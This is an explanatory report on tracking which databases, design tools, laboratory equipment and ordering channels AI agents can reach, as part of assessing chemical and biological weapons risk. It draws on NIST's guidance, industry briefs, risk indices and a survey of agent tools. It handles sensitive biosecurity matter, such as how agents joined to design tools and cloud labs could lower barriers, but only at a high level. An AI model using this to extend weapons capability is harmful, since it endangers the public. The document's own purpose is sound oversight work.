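# Monitoring what data and tools AI systems can reach, as part of chemical and biological risk assessment

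## What it means to monitor an AI system's access to data and tools

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Developers and their customers now connect such models to scientific databases, design software, web browsers and, in some cases, laboratory equipment that runs on written instructions. Each connection changes what a person can do with the model, and the connections can change without a new model coming out. Anyone assessing whether AI could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon therefore has to track both the model and its connections.

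### The recommendation and its standing

The advice to monitor AI systems' access to data and tools comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency that develops technical standards and guidance. It appears in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a supplement on generative AI usually known by its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile. At the end of a short passage on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, NIST advises that ongoing assessments of the risk would benefit from monitoring both how far "AI tools" can help someone plan for CBRN weapons and "GAI [generative AI] systems' connection or access to relevant data and tools". The first "tools" means the AI systems themselves. The second means the things those systems can reach, which is the only sense that matters for tracking access.

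NIST was firmer in the draft it released for comment in April 2024, where it wrote that both things "should be carefully monitored". In the final version, it tells people who already assess the risk that monitoring would improve their work, which is much weaker than telling anyone to start.

NIST also renamed the risk. The draft called it "CBRN Information" and described it as easier access to harmful information. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) objected that this definition covered general facts about well-known pathogens, which add little to anyone's ability to do harm, but excluded a laboratory robot that builds something dangerous without giving anyone "eased access to information". The Center proposed "CBRN Capabilities" instead, and said that combining general-purpose AI with specialised AI tools or automated laboratory equipment could be much more worrying than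 access to information. The final profile uses "CBRN Information or Capabilities", and its definition now includes design capabilities. NIST did not adopt the Center's other request, to treat the four kinds of weapon separately.

In 2024 NIST wrote, citing recent studies, that language models offered would-be attackers "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries". It said that making and using a chemical or biological agent would still take expertise, materials and infrastructure, and that some of the capabilities in the passage were beyond existing systems. NIST left open the main question of how much AI matters, which depends on what stops malicious actors and whether AI helps them overcome that obstacle. If the obstacle is hands-on skill or equipment, better information doesn't help an attacker much.

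That reassurance does not cover the second half of the recommendation. The Johns Hopkins Center pointed out in its comment that none of the small studies so far had assessed how language models and biological design tools work together. The studies looked at people getting answers from a model, so they could not show what happens when the model operates specialised software, which researchers have only more recently begun to test. The studies are also old for this field, so NIST's 2024 summary is not a reliable description of current systems.

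The profile itself has a second gap. Most of it consists of numbered actions for organisations to take, and none of them repeats the advice about connections. Two come close. One is to consider "dependencies between GAI and other IT or data systems" when sorting systems into risk tiers. Another is to monitor systems after release, particularly for CBRN and cyber risks and for false output. A third action lists what to record about each system in an inventory, including the underlying model, the origin of its data and known faults, but it leaves out the tools the system can call, so an organisation could work through every action without recording what its AI can reach.

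The profile is voluntary. NIST wrote it under Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, as he reported to Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). A further order, which the Federal Register (2025) printed on 31 January, directed the president's advisers on science, AI and national security to review all actions taken under the revoked order, which include the profile. In mid-2026, NIST still listed the profile on its *AI Risk Management Framework* website, next to a notice that the main framework is under revision. On the site that carries the text of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the agency explains that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate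 change. None of these changes affects the CBRN passage, but the profile has whole sections on misinformation, bias and environmental impact, so NIST may well revise it to match.

The revocation withdrew the instruction to write the profile, but following the profile's advice had always been voluntary, so little changed in practice for anyone who found it sensible. The case for monitoring connections has to rest on how these systems work.

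### Agents, tools and connections

Suppose a student asks an AI agent for the shape of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. An agent is a language model set up to take many steps towards a goal and to call tools on the way. A tool is a function the agent can call to read data, analyse it or change something outside the model.

The agent writes a short structured request that names a protein database and the protein. The software around the model sends the request and returns the database's reply to the model as text. The request and reply together make up one tool call. The reply contains the protein's sequence, which is the order of the amino acids in its chains. In a second tool call, the agent passes the sequence to a structure predictor, a program that estimates how the chains fold and how reliable the estimate is for each stretch. The agent then explains the result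 to the student in ordinary language.

The structure predictor is a biological tool, meaning software that predicts, analyses or designs biological molecules or sequences. These tools are often AI models themselves. NIST's profile uses a narrower term, "chemical and biological design tools", for specialised AI systems that are trained on scientific data and help with design. Most work with biological tools is ordinary research, and the student's question is harmless.

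The agent can reach the database and the predictor because somebody has connected it to each. Many such connections now run through MCP servers, which are small programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used open standard. The server supplies a list of its tools, with a description of each and the inputs it needs, and the model picks from the list. Connections are easy to add because whoever runs the agent only has to change a few settings, without retraining the model. The server's operator can also add tools to the list, and the agent's owner may not notice.

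Some connections let an AI system control physical machines. An automated laboratory runs experiments from software instructions, and a cloud laboratory sells that service remotely. If the student's agent could place an order with a cloud laboratory, a tool call would start an experiment. The Johns Hopkins Center noted in 2024 that researchers could already rent such machines part-time and remotely, and that language models had shown some ability to direct laboratory robots even without being trained to do so.

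### Capability, connection and use

An assessor needs to distinguish a model's capability (what it can do), its connections (what it can reach) and its use (what people or agents do with it). Any of these can change while the other two stay the same, as the example of the student's agent shows.

Suppose the developer switches to a newer model and changes nothing else. The old model reported a badly predicted stretch of the protein as a firm finding. The new one checks the confidence scores and warns the student that this part of the prediction is unreliable. Both models used the same two tools to answer the same question, so only capability has changed.

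A change in the tools an agent can reach can change what the student gets done, even if the model stays the same. If the owner of the structure predictor puts it behind a login, the agent can still fetch a sequence but can no longer predict its shape, so the student can do less. If the university adds a tool that compares the predicted shape with known ones, the student can do more. In both cases, the model would score the same as before on any test without tools.

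The way people use an AI system can change without any technical change. For example, a student might ask an agent about one protein, and someone might later run the same agent on four thousand. The model and its connections would be the same, and only the record of tool calls would look different. There is probably a good reason for the larger run, such as a thesis deadline. But without that record, an assessor who had tested the model thoroughly and kept a perfect list of its connections would not know about the change.

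So the three call for different kinds of evidence. Tests measure capability, an inventory records connections, and logs show use.

The boundaries are less clear than the example suggests. A model that cannot operate a tool gains nothing from being connected to it, so changing the model can make a previously unused connection useful. A sufficiently capable model can also sometimes do without the connection. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, warns that advanced systems may increasingly be able to approximate what a restricted tool does by working from published papers, documentation and open-source software. An agent that can browse the web and run its own code can also reach many resources that nobody deliberately connected to it. A list of connections therefore shows only the minimum a system can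 reach, and some agents can reach considerably more.

Monitoring access is also different from checking training data. In several of its numbered actions, NIST asks organisations to look for CBRN information in training data, and the Johns Hopkins Center had criticised the draft for concentrating on that stage. Cleaning the training data affects what a model learns but not what it can look up later. If a developer removes text before training and a customer then connects the model to a database that contains the same text, much of the effect of the cleaning may be lost.

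The usual measure of whether this access matters is uplift, which is how much better a person or agent does a task with a given aid than without it. Evaluators have to state the baseline they are comparing against. NIST's remark about minimal assistance, for example, was about uplift over a search engine. To learn what connecting a model to a tool adds, the baseline should be the same model without the tool. Comparing against a person who uses the tool without the model can give a very different answer. An expert who runs structure predictors every week may gain almost nothing from an agent that helps a student a great deal.

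### Why a combination can carry more risk than its parts

The Frontier Model Forum claims that combining AI agents with biological tools may create risks that neither presents to the same degree alone. It also claims that assessors may miss those risks if they examine each part separately. The second claim matters more for monitoring, because it means that honest, reassuring reviews of the model and the tool are not enough to show that the combination is safe.

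Advanced biological software is hard to use. According to the Forum, users often have to know which tool suits the task, type commands, prepare inputs in the right form, write scripts, interpret technical output and fit several tools together. Without an agent, the student would have had a file of coordinates and no way to interpret it. The model could have described haemoglobin from its training without the predictor, but it would have had no calculation to draw on for an unfamiliar protein. In this example, combining the two reduces the skill a person needs to use existing tools but does not advance the science.

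The Forum calls this lowering barriers to entry, and it mainly concerns people without training. The Forum also worries about a higher ceiling of harm, where experts use agents to coordinate design and optimisation across several tools and reach results that would otherwise be impractical. The two concerns would need different tests because a connection that helps a novice a lot may not help a specialist at all.

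There are decent reasons for doubt. The Forum calls its concerns preliminary and phrases nearly all of them with "may" or "could". It based them partly on conversations with experts, many of whom work at its member companies. It also grants that tools vary widely in risk, and it puts many defensive or analytical ones, such as those for quality control, outside its main focus. NIST's earlier point about physical work also still applies, because a digital design is far from a working weapon.

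But that last point is also the best argument for tracking connections. NIST's reassurance depended on the need for expertise and infrastructure. A tool that an agent can run for a novice reduces the need for expertise, and a connection to an automated laboratory could reduce the need for infrastructure. If the reassurance stops being true, a new connection is one of the likelier reasons, and somebody has to be monitoring connections to notice it.

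### The order of the work

An organisation must first choose what to track. NIST wrote of "relevant" data and tools without defining the word, and an agent with a web browser can reach almost everything public, so a list without a scope would be endless. Once the organisation has set a scope, it can list the connections within it and who can use them.

Testing comes after listing because running the same model with and without a tool on realistic tasks takes time and specialist judgement. Only some connections will be tested, and the list lets an assessor choose them sensibly. The results then help the assessor decide what to monitor once people are using the system. Monitoring an agent also differs from monitoring a chatbot. The Frontier Model Forum expects the relevant signs to be spread across an agent's tool calls, code execution and data access, where a review of single questions and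 answers would miss them.

The last job is reassessing, which means repeating the process from the start. A new model, a new tool on a server's list or an odd pattern in the logs can make an earlier test result out of date. If the university connects the student's agent to a cloud laboratory next term, the old assessment will no longer describe the system accurately.

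## Deciding which data and tools to track

Since NIST left "relevant" undefined, whoever runs an agent has to decide which data and tools to track. Most connections, such as a calendar or a spell checker, have nothing to do with chemical or biological weapons. A team that records every connection with equal care will probably soon stop keeping the record. It helps to sort connections by what they give an agent, then grade the ones that could matter.

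### What each kind of connection gives an agent

The first difference between connections is whether they let an AI system read, analyse or act. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses a similar division to classify agents' tools.

Web and literature search lets a model read the current text of a particular source, including text that a developer removed from the training data. Without search, the model's knowledge stops at the date of its training data, and it tends to recall the gist of a paper better than the details. A full web browser also lets an agent fill in forms, so a connection that appears to be read-only may be able to place orders.

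Scientific databases give AI systems exact records of sequences, protein structures or chemicals in a form that other software accepts. A language model is an unreliable source for a protein sequence several hundred letters long, and a few wrong letters can make the sequence useless. Some databases also supply thousands of records at once, which matters because developers train biological AI models on large amounts of data.

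Design and prediction software lets the agent run calculations that a model cannot reliably do in words, and design programs can propose molecules or sequences that no database contains. This class is too broad to track as a whole. The Frontier Model Forum concentrates on tools that contribute materially to biological design, engineering, optimisation or experimental planning, or that help to make further tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), describes predicting what a protein does, improving an existing protein and designing a working new one as distinct technical achievements. A tool that can do one of these may be far from able to do the next.

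General code execution is hard to classify because an agent that can write and run programs can install open-source software, convert one tool's output into another's input, and repeat an analysis thousands of times. The Forum expects that people without training may use agents to assemble or adapt biological tools for narrow tasks. An assessor should record how much computing power the agent's code can use and whether it has internet access, since that access can let it reach tools that nobody deliberately connected.

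Laboratory equipment lets an agent carry out physical steps and returns measurements, so the agent can test a prediction and correct it. Chan and colleagues describe systems that planned and ran chemical reactions by connecting GPT-4, a 2023 language model from OpenAI, to chemistry software and automated equipment. They also conclude from controlled laboratory studies that physical execution and hands-on know-how remain substantial barriers.

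Ordering channels also let an agent act, by obtaining synthetic DNA, chemicals or contract experiments through someone's customer account and payment method. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a digital sequence into a physical molecule. An ordering connection may be as simple as a web form and a card number and still deserve more attention than a sophisticated prediction tool.

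Planning data is the hardest class to define precisely. It is data that would help someone prepare a CBRN attack, as distinct from general scientific knowledge. An agent reads it like any other text. The Forum worries that agents could reduce the practical burden of a harmful project by coordinating tasks and adapting plans, even where the science stays just as hard. But nearly all of this information is harmless in ordinary use, so listing every source is impractical. A sensible scope covers restricted holdings. For example, a public authority that connects an agent to its confidential emergency plans should list that connection, but it should leave out a map service, which would make the list longer without making it more useful.

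### Grading tools

The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* is the fullest public attempt to grade biological tools. Toby Webster and colleagues published it in September 2025 as a joint project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe, the European arm of the research organisation RAND. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe describes the method in a slide presentation, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026). The team defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the automation of experiments, then searched for tools in each category and shortlisted some of the most advanced. They assessed each shortlisted tool's "misuse-relevant capabilities" and its maturity and availability, and combined the results into a single score.

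The search found 1,131 tools according to Zakaria and 1,107 according to Chan and colleagues. Both report that the tools came from 76 countries. The team assessed 57 in detail. According to RAND's project page, *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the team rated 13 of the 57 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning that each needs a follow-up assessment. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

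Chan and colleagues report that 82.5% of the 57 tools had at least one open-source component. They also report that 61.5% of the tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source, which matches 8 of the 13 Red tools. They found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and how easy it was to get, so an assessor cannot judge how hazardous a tool is by whether it requires a login or is free to download.

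The 57 were leading tools, so the finding that nearly one in four was Red cannot be applied to the other thousand or so. The results also go out of date quickly. Chan and colleagues report that developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. RAND calls existing assessments "mostly static and descriptive" and is building the Observatory as a continuously updated successor.

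The Index's main limitation for monitoring connections is that it grades each tool in isolation. Zakaria warns that the risk "fundamentally changes" once someone connects a tool to general-purpose AI or builds it into a system that automates repeated design. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to consider at least the tool's maturity and the behaviour of the AI system using it.

RAND has also developed a method for scoring biological changes on two axes, according to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly (2026), a site that digests policy research. The axes are the potential severity of the change and the technical skill an actor would need to make it. An AI agent is likely to affect the skill needed. If it does the skilled part of the work, a score based on what people can do unaided will understate the risk.

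Experts disagree about how to gather the evidence for such grades. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, proposed that governments regularly survey the scientific literature for signs of dangerous capabilities. It warned that red-teaming biological tools, which means deliberately trying to get harmful results from them, could create new knowledge about weapons. Zakaria recommends red-teaming the priority tools urgently. The two positions are compatible if testers work only on a computer and use harmless stand-ins, but most organisations could carry out only the literature survey themselves.

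A grade is most useful when it leads to a decision. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, ties access to a tool's risk level and sets criteria for who counts as a legitimate user. An organisation could apply this to its own agents by deciding in advance which grades require a check on the user.

### Grading data

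Data needs a separate scale, because a database has no capabilities to score. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) calls for controls on a narrow set of pathogen data. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), defines five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). The levels rank data by what an AI model could learn from training on it, and are unrelated to the similarly named safety levels for laboratories.

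| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access rule | Examples of security measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which means the vast majority of biological data | No restriction; monitoring is optional | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect complex organisms | Managed access | Audit logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behaviour |
| BDL-2 | Traits of animal viruses, such as the range of species they infect | Accredited identity | The above, plus hardware keys and watermarks |
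| BDL-3 | Traits of human viruses, such as how easily they spread | Approval of the particular use | The above, inside a trusted research environment |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make human viruses more dangerous than known natural forms | Pre-screening | The above, plus facial recognition and recorded data origins |

In a trusted research environment, approved users run their code where the data is held, and only checked results can leave. Such an environment could also host an AI agent, because the operator controls everything that the code inside can reach.

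There is some evidence that the choice of data matters. Bloomfield and colleagues point to two biological models whose developers left certain viral data out of training, and both did poorly on related virus tasks. But the ranking also assumes that data on how viruses behave is more hazardous than plain sequences. The paper acknowledges that several models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and says the levels would need revising if models can learn enough that way.

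More than 100 researchers have endorsed data controls in principle, according to the companion paper, though Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) went further, reporting that they had endorsed the framework itself. The levels remain a proposal. No universal framework regulates such data, as Iraola Iribarren (2026) noted in the Euronews article *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens*. US federal repositories have further to go, since Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, describes their biological data as fragmented and ungoverned and is still asking agencies to agree on shared tiers.

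An assessor can use the BDL scheme to grade connections, but it fits imperfectly. The levels are meant for training data, and an agent that looks up one record gains far less than a model trained on a million. The same database might therefore need a higher grade if the connection allows bulk downloads. The proposed rules would also cover only newly created data, so they would exclude the existing public archives that agents already search. Every level above BDL-0 is defined in terms of viruses, so data on bacteria, toxins or industrial chemicals falls into BDL-0 by default. A BDL-0 grade therefore doesn't mean that such data is safe.

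The definitions also leave a lot to judgement. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise US research policy for asking scientists what is "reasonably anticipated" to follow from an experiment, yet their own definitions of the four upper levels use the same phrase. They accept that the categories need more work and want an independent board to turn them into objective rules. They would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, so a database's level could drop suddenly for good public-health reasons.

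### Chemistry

Chemistry's grading scheme is older than biology's and long predates AI agents. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts named chemicals into three schedules, broadly by the danger they pose as weapons and the extent of their peaceful use. It also bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not the chemical appears in a schedule. The schedules are useful for an ordering channel, where the agent has to name what it is buying, but they do not grade databases, design programs or laboratory robots.

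The Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, set up a working group on AI. Its final report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is listed in CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*. The group's terms of reference, summarised in a slide presentation (OPCW, 2026), included "Risks and indicators of misuse", responsible use, and tools that could help the OPCW do its own work. Two of the four subgroups dealt with subjects that bear on what an agent should be able to reach. One covered prediction, synthesis and production, and the other covered the curation and protection of data.

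*Mind the Chemical Gap*, an online commentary, argues that safety tests of leading AI models measure biological risk in detail and mostly ignore chemical weapons. This is one commentator's view, but it fits how data and tools are currently graded. Chemistry appears to have no public census of AI tools on the scale of the Global Risk Index and no counterpart to the Biosecurity Data Levels. The Index does include a category for designing small biomolecules, which overlaps slightly with chemistry.

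The lack of a published scheme for grading chemical tools matters because a tool's stated purpose can be a poor guide to its risk. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers used a drug-discovery model to generate tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours. An assessor who relied on the model's stated purpose would have classed it as a medical tool. Until someone publishes a chemical scheme, assessors will have to apply the Index's criteria to chemistry software by hand.

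### Named lists and functional grades

An organisation can define its scope by listing tools by name or by describing the functions that put a tool in scope. Lists are much easier to check, because two people who compare an agent's connections with a list should reach the same answer, and a script can do the comparison every night. Bloomfield and colleagues want data rules that leave little room for local, subjective decisions, which is a good argument for lists.

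Lists go out of date. The member states of the Chemical Weapons Convention first amended its schedules in 2019, more than twenty years after it took effect, and software changes far faster than chemicals do. Lists can also have gaps from the start. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Hau Sorensen et al., 2026), a short hackathon paper, compared a specialist database of protein-engineering models with a general register of AI models. For one family of tools, the specialist database held several versions but the general register held only the original, so an organisation that relied on the register would have missed the newer ones.

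A malicious reader could also use a public list of high-risk tools to decide where to start. The Global Risk Index does not name the 57 tools it assessed, and Manlangit and colleagues interpret that as a deliberate precaution. They do not name high-capability tools in their own ratings either, because such a list could serve as a "roadmap for misuse". They published their code but withheld the files that link tools to risks. RAND has since drafted a framework to help institutions decide whether to publish hazardous biosecurity findings.

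Because of this caution, a company that connects its agent to a protein tool cannot look up whether that tool is one of the 13 rated Red. RAND's Observatory will publish summaries on a public website but reserve detailed assessments for trusted government audiences. It also plans a calculator for developers of biological tools to estimate their own tool's risk. Neither the detailed assessments nor the calculator is meant for a company that only connects an agent to someone else's tool.

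Grading by function avoids some of these problems. A description such as "proposes new protein sequences" covers newly released tools and reveals little. But grading by function takes more expertise, and assessors may disagree. Zakaria also warns that rigid categories miss cases at the boundaries, especially as the distinction between biological tools and general AI becomes less clear.

It is probably best for an organisation to publish a description of the functions it tracks and keep a private, dated list of the tools it has judged to meet that description. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly pairs its schedules with a general ban. The organisation should also store the grades separately from its ordinary software inventory, because a leaked list of high-grade tools would do as much damage as a published one.

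### A worked example

Suppose a detergent company runs an agent for its enzyme chemists. The agent is connected to an index of chemistry papers, a program that redesigns enzymes to survive in hot water, and a cloud laboratory that tests protein samples. An assessor grades each connection by its function, maturity, openness and power to act.

| Connection | Function | Maturity | Openness | Power to act |
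|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper index | Low: finds published text | High: reliable for years | High: free to anyone | Low: none |
| Enzyme designer | High: proposes new proteins | Low: most designs fail when tested | High: anyone can download it | Low: none |
| Cloud laboratory link | Medium: runs tests the contract allows | High: commercial service | Low: contract customers only | High: starts physical experiments |

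Turning the grades into numbers and adding them up gives the wrong result, because the four questions being graded are not interchangeable. With one point for low, two for medium and three for high, the laboratory link scores 9, and the paper index and the enzyme designer both score 8, even though a program that designs proteins deserves more attention than a literature search.

It is better for the assessor to use each grade for a separate decision. Function and power to act determine how closely to watch a connection. The paper index needs only an entry in the inventory, while the designer and the laboratory link need logs and a test of what they add to the model's capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum suggests extra authorisation and human review for higher-risk work. For example, a chemist might approve each laboratory order before it goes out.

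A tool's maturity determines how soon it should be reassessed. The enzyme designer is unreliable today, but its next version may be reliable, so the assessor should regrade it with every release.

The company can do less about a risk when the tool is openly available. If it disconnects the laboratory, the agent can no longer run experiments there. But disconnecting the enzyme designer would achieve little, because anyone can still download the program, and so can an agent that runs code with internet access. The company might also lose its record of how people use the tool.

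The assessor also has to grade connections in combination. The designer seemed less worrying on its own because its maturity is low and most of its proposals fail. With the cloud laboratory, however, the agent can test those proposals and use the measurements in the next round of designs. A program that is right one time in twenty is much more useful to someone who can cheaply test a hundred designs. The assessor should enter the pair as a fourth item and grade it above either connection alone.

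## Building an inventory of connections

The assessor at the detergent company had three connections to grade and could have named them from memory. Nobody could do this in a larger organisation, where research teams, IT staff and individual users all add connections independently. An assessor there needs a written inventory, and two kinds are useful. An organisation's own register lists what its AI systems can reach today. A survey of public tools covers what anyone's agent could reach, including tools unknown to the organisation.

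### The entries in a register

A register covers four kinds of connection. Built-in tools come with the AI product, as web search and code execution often do. Connectors are ready-made links to outside services that a user or administrator can switch on. Customer-defined functions are programs that a customer's staff write for the model to call, for example to look up a sample in the company's freezer records. Partner integrations are links that another company builds and runs, and may change without asking anyone.

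The developer of a model and the customer that deploys it each see only some of the model's connections. The developer knows its built-in tools well. For a function that the customer defines, though, the developer may see only the name and description that the model reads, because the program runs on the customer's computers. The customer knows what the function does but may know very little about the built-in tools. Both need to keep a register, although neither register will be complete.

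NIST's 2024 profile left tools out of its advice on inventories, but the agency's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published in August 2025, sets out ways to classify the tools that agents use. The ideas came from a workshop of about 140 experts that January. One scheme sorts tools by purpose into perception, reasoning and action. Another sorts them by what they may do (read only, write within limits, or write freely) and whether they work in a trusted setting. A web browser, for example, is classed as writing within limits in an untrusted setting. NIST suggests using such schemes alongside the 2024 profile when assessing risk.

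For chemical and biological risk, an entry needs at least six fields. The table shows how the detergent company might fill them in for three more connections.

| Field | Protein database (connector) | Laboratory notebook (customer-defined function) | Code execution (built-in tool) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Looks up sequences and structures | Searches and adds experiment records | Writes and runs programs |
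| Data reached | Public records | The company's enzyme results | Any site on the approved network list |
| Permission | Read only | Limited write | Write |
| Who can switch it on | Any user | Administrator | Any user; the administrator sets the network list |
| Owner | Research computing | Enzyme team | IT security |
| Last test | March 2026, current model | Never | January 2026, previous model |

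The owner should be whoever would hear first that the tool had changed. The last field needs the model as well as the date, since a newer model may use the same connection better. In this table, two of the three connections have no valid test, which the company might not have noticed otherwise. "Never" is an acceptable entry if the assessor has decided that the connection can wait.

### Life-science connectors in 2026

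The leading developers now offer agents with ready-made connections to biology and chemistry databases. These agents are ordinary research products, and their documentation contains much of the information needed for a register.

In *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic announced an app that gives researchers an agent with databases, analysis software and computing power. According to *Connectors and skills*, Anthropic's documentation for the app, the standard connectors to public databases are read-only, need no account and are on by default. Users can turn them off one at a time, or block a group of databases through the app's list of permitted network addresses. Four other connectors, mostly to research papers and trial records, appear on business plans only after an administrator adds them. When users add their own connector,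 the app asks them to approve each tool for a single use, a conversation, a project or everywhere.

So "who can switch it on" has three answers within one product, and it also depends on the customer's plan. According to Anthropic's *Claude Science (beta)*, administrators on business plans must enable the app before staff can use it, except on the discounted plan for academic and non-profit scientists, where it is on by default. A university might therefore wrongly assume that its administrators had made a decision about the app.

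The words "read only" can also mislead, because they describe the connectors and not everything the agent can do. The same app writes computing jobs and submits them to a laboratory's own cluster, so an agent can use what it reads in large calculations. An assessor who looked only at the connectors would miss this and record that the system cannot change anything. Anthropic says the app asks before reaching new resources and lets the user review or revoke each decision.

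OpenAI has restricted its specialised biology model more tightly than the connections. According to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), the company offers the model, GPT‑Rosalind, only through trusted access, meaning only to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked. But the plugin released with it is free, and anyone can use it to connect OpenAI's ordinary models to more than 50 public databases, literature sources and biology tools. This is reasonable if most of the risk comes from the specialised model, and the databases are public anyway. However, the announcement includes test results for GPT‑Rosalind but none for an ordinary model with the plugin, which is the combination most people can use. A register should have separate entries for GPT‑Rosalind with the plugin and an ordinary model with the plugin, with a test date for each.

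Google's *Gemini for Science* describes a similar bundle of skills, which draw on more than 30 life-science databases and tools and run on Google's agent platform. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that independent evaluators tested another product, Co-Scientist, for CBRN misuse, and that the company then built custom filters to flag unethical research goals. Such evaluations belong under "last test", but an assessor would still want to know which version the evaluators used and which tools they had switched on.

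These products are hard to compare by size. Anthropic's launch announcement cites more than 60 "skills and connectors", while its product page cites more than 60 scientific databases. The main table in the documentation lists 16 connectors, which together reach 47 named sources. One connector can also give access to far more than its name suggests. Anthropic's *Getting Started with Claude for Life Sciences* describes one that leads to a library of over 600 scientific tools, and another that leads to a different company's AI agent. A register should therefore have an entry for each tool, grouped by connector. If a connector leads to another agent, the assessor has to ask that agent's operator what the agent can reach.

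The data a connector can reach may differ from one user to the next. Anthropic's support article *Getting started with Claude for Life Sciences* says that its connector to a platform for research records keeps each user's existing permissions. This is good security practice, but it leaves no single answer for "data reached", so the entry should describe what the user with the widest access can reach.

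Skills are a borderline case. In Anthropic's products, a skill is a set of written instructions that the agent loads when it is relevant to a task, and some skills explain how to run a particular prediction program. The instructions may not open a new connection, but they could make the agent good at using a program it previously used badly, so skills are worth listing next to the tools they explain.

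### Keeping the register accurate

It is safer to build the inventory from the file that controls the agent than from a list typed up once a year, which will soon be wrong. *Mimosa Framework* (2026), a paper on groups of agents that carry out scientific research, includes such a file, which marks each tool server as enabled or disabled. The researchers left on code execution, image analysis and file-handling tools. They turned off web search, browser automation and a tool that recognises molecular structures, to limit what the agents could do and make the experiments easier to reproduce. A file like this is hard to neglect, because a server won't work unless it is enabled there.

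The file gives only each server's location and whether it is on. *Mozi* (2026), a paper on agents for drug discovery, includes a more readable table that describes each server's tools and purpose. Neither has a field for the server's owner or last test, so an assessor would have to add those by hand.

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a stricter practice for mature organisations, in which agents cannot use a tool in production until its definition, version and owner are in a central registry. This stops people from adding tools unnoticed, but a registered tool can still change. MCP servers list their own tools, so a script can fetch every list each night and report what is new.

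### The UK survey of public tools

A register lists only the tools that an organisation has connected. To get warning of others, the organisation needs somebody to look at what developers are publishing. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) catalogues 177,436 tools that developers created for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Merlin Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, describes the collection as the largest of its kind.

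He first searched GitHub, the site where many programmers publish their code, for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star from a user. He added servers from Smithery, a registry for MCP servers, and used two well-known lists to make sure he had included prominent servers. This produced 73,338 candidates. After he removed duplicates and unstarred projects, a language model checked that each remaining entry was an actual server, not just documentation, which left 19,388. The model then extracted the name and description of every tool from each project's README, the text file that introduces the project.

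Next, the model labelled each tool as perception, reasoning or action, following NIST's scheme. Fetching a database record counts as perception, calculating statistics as reasoning, and editing a file or moving a robot as action. The model also labelled each server as narrow if it works in one defined setting, such as a single database, or general if it gives access to something like the whole web or a whole computer.

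To check the labels, 14 people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each classified 100 tools or servers without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model 81% of the time when choosing between perception, reasoning and action, and 72% of the time when choosing between narrow and general. People often agree by chance when there are only two options, and after correcting for this, the narrow-or-general score was only 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement.

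Stein also matched the tools to kinds of work, using O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. It contains 18,796 tasks, too many for the model to process at once, so the model chose one of 12 broad domains, then one of about 33 groups within that domain, then one of about 47 tasks within that group. People agreed with its choice of domain for 74% of tools. The finer choices were less reliable, so Stein relies mainly on the domains. To estimate the stakes, he used a survey in which workers rate how much their decisions affect other people or their employer.

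Finally, to estimate which tools people used, he took monthly download counts from the two main sites that distribute JavaScript and Python packages. He found counts for 3,854 of the servers, which held 42,498 tools. The counts cover whole servers, so he treated each download as one use of every tool on the server.

Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. (The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same work, gives the starting figure as 24%.) Most of the rise came from tools that operate a browser or a computer. General tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads. Total monthly downloads grew from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026.

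This is good evidence that developers now mostly install tools that can change things, but it comes mostly from a few popular products. Among the JavaScript servers, 13 accounted for 79% of downloads, and Stein acknowledges that a few wrong labels among the most popular servers could affect the results. Perception tools were still the largest group by number published, at 51%, compared with 36% for action tools. Download shares are also a very poor measure of weapons risk, because an obscure tool with a single user could matter more than a browser tool with a million.

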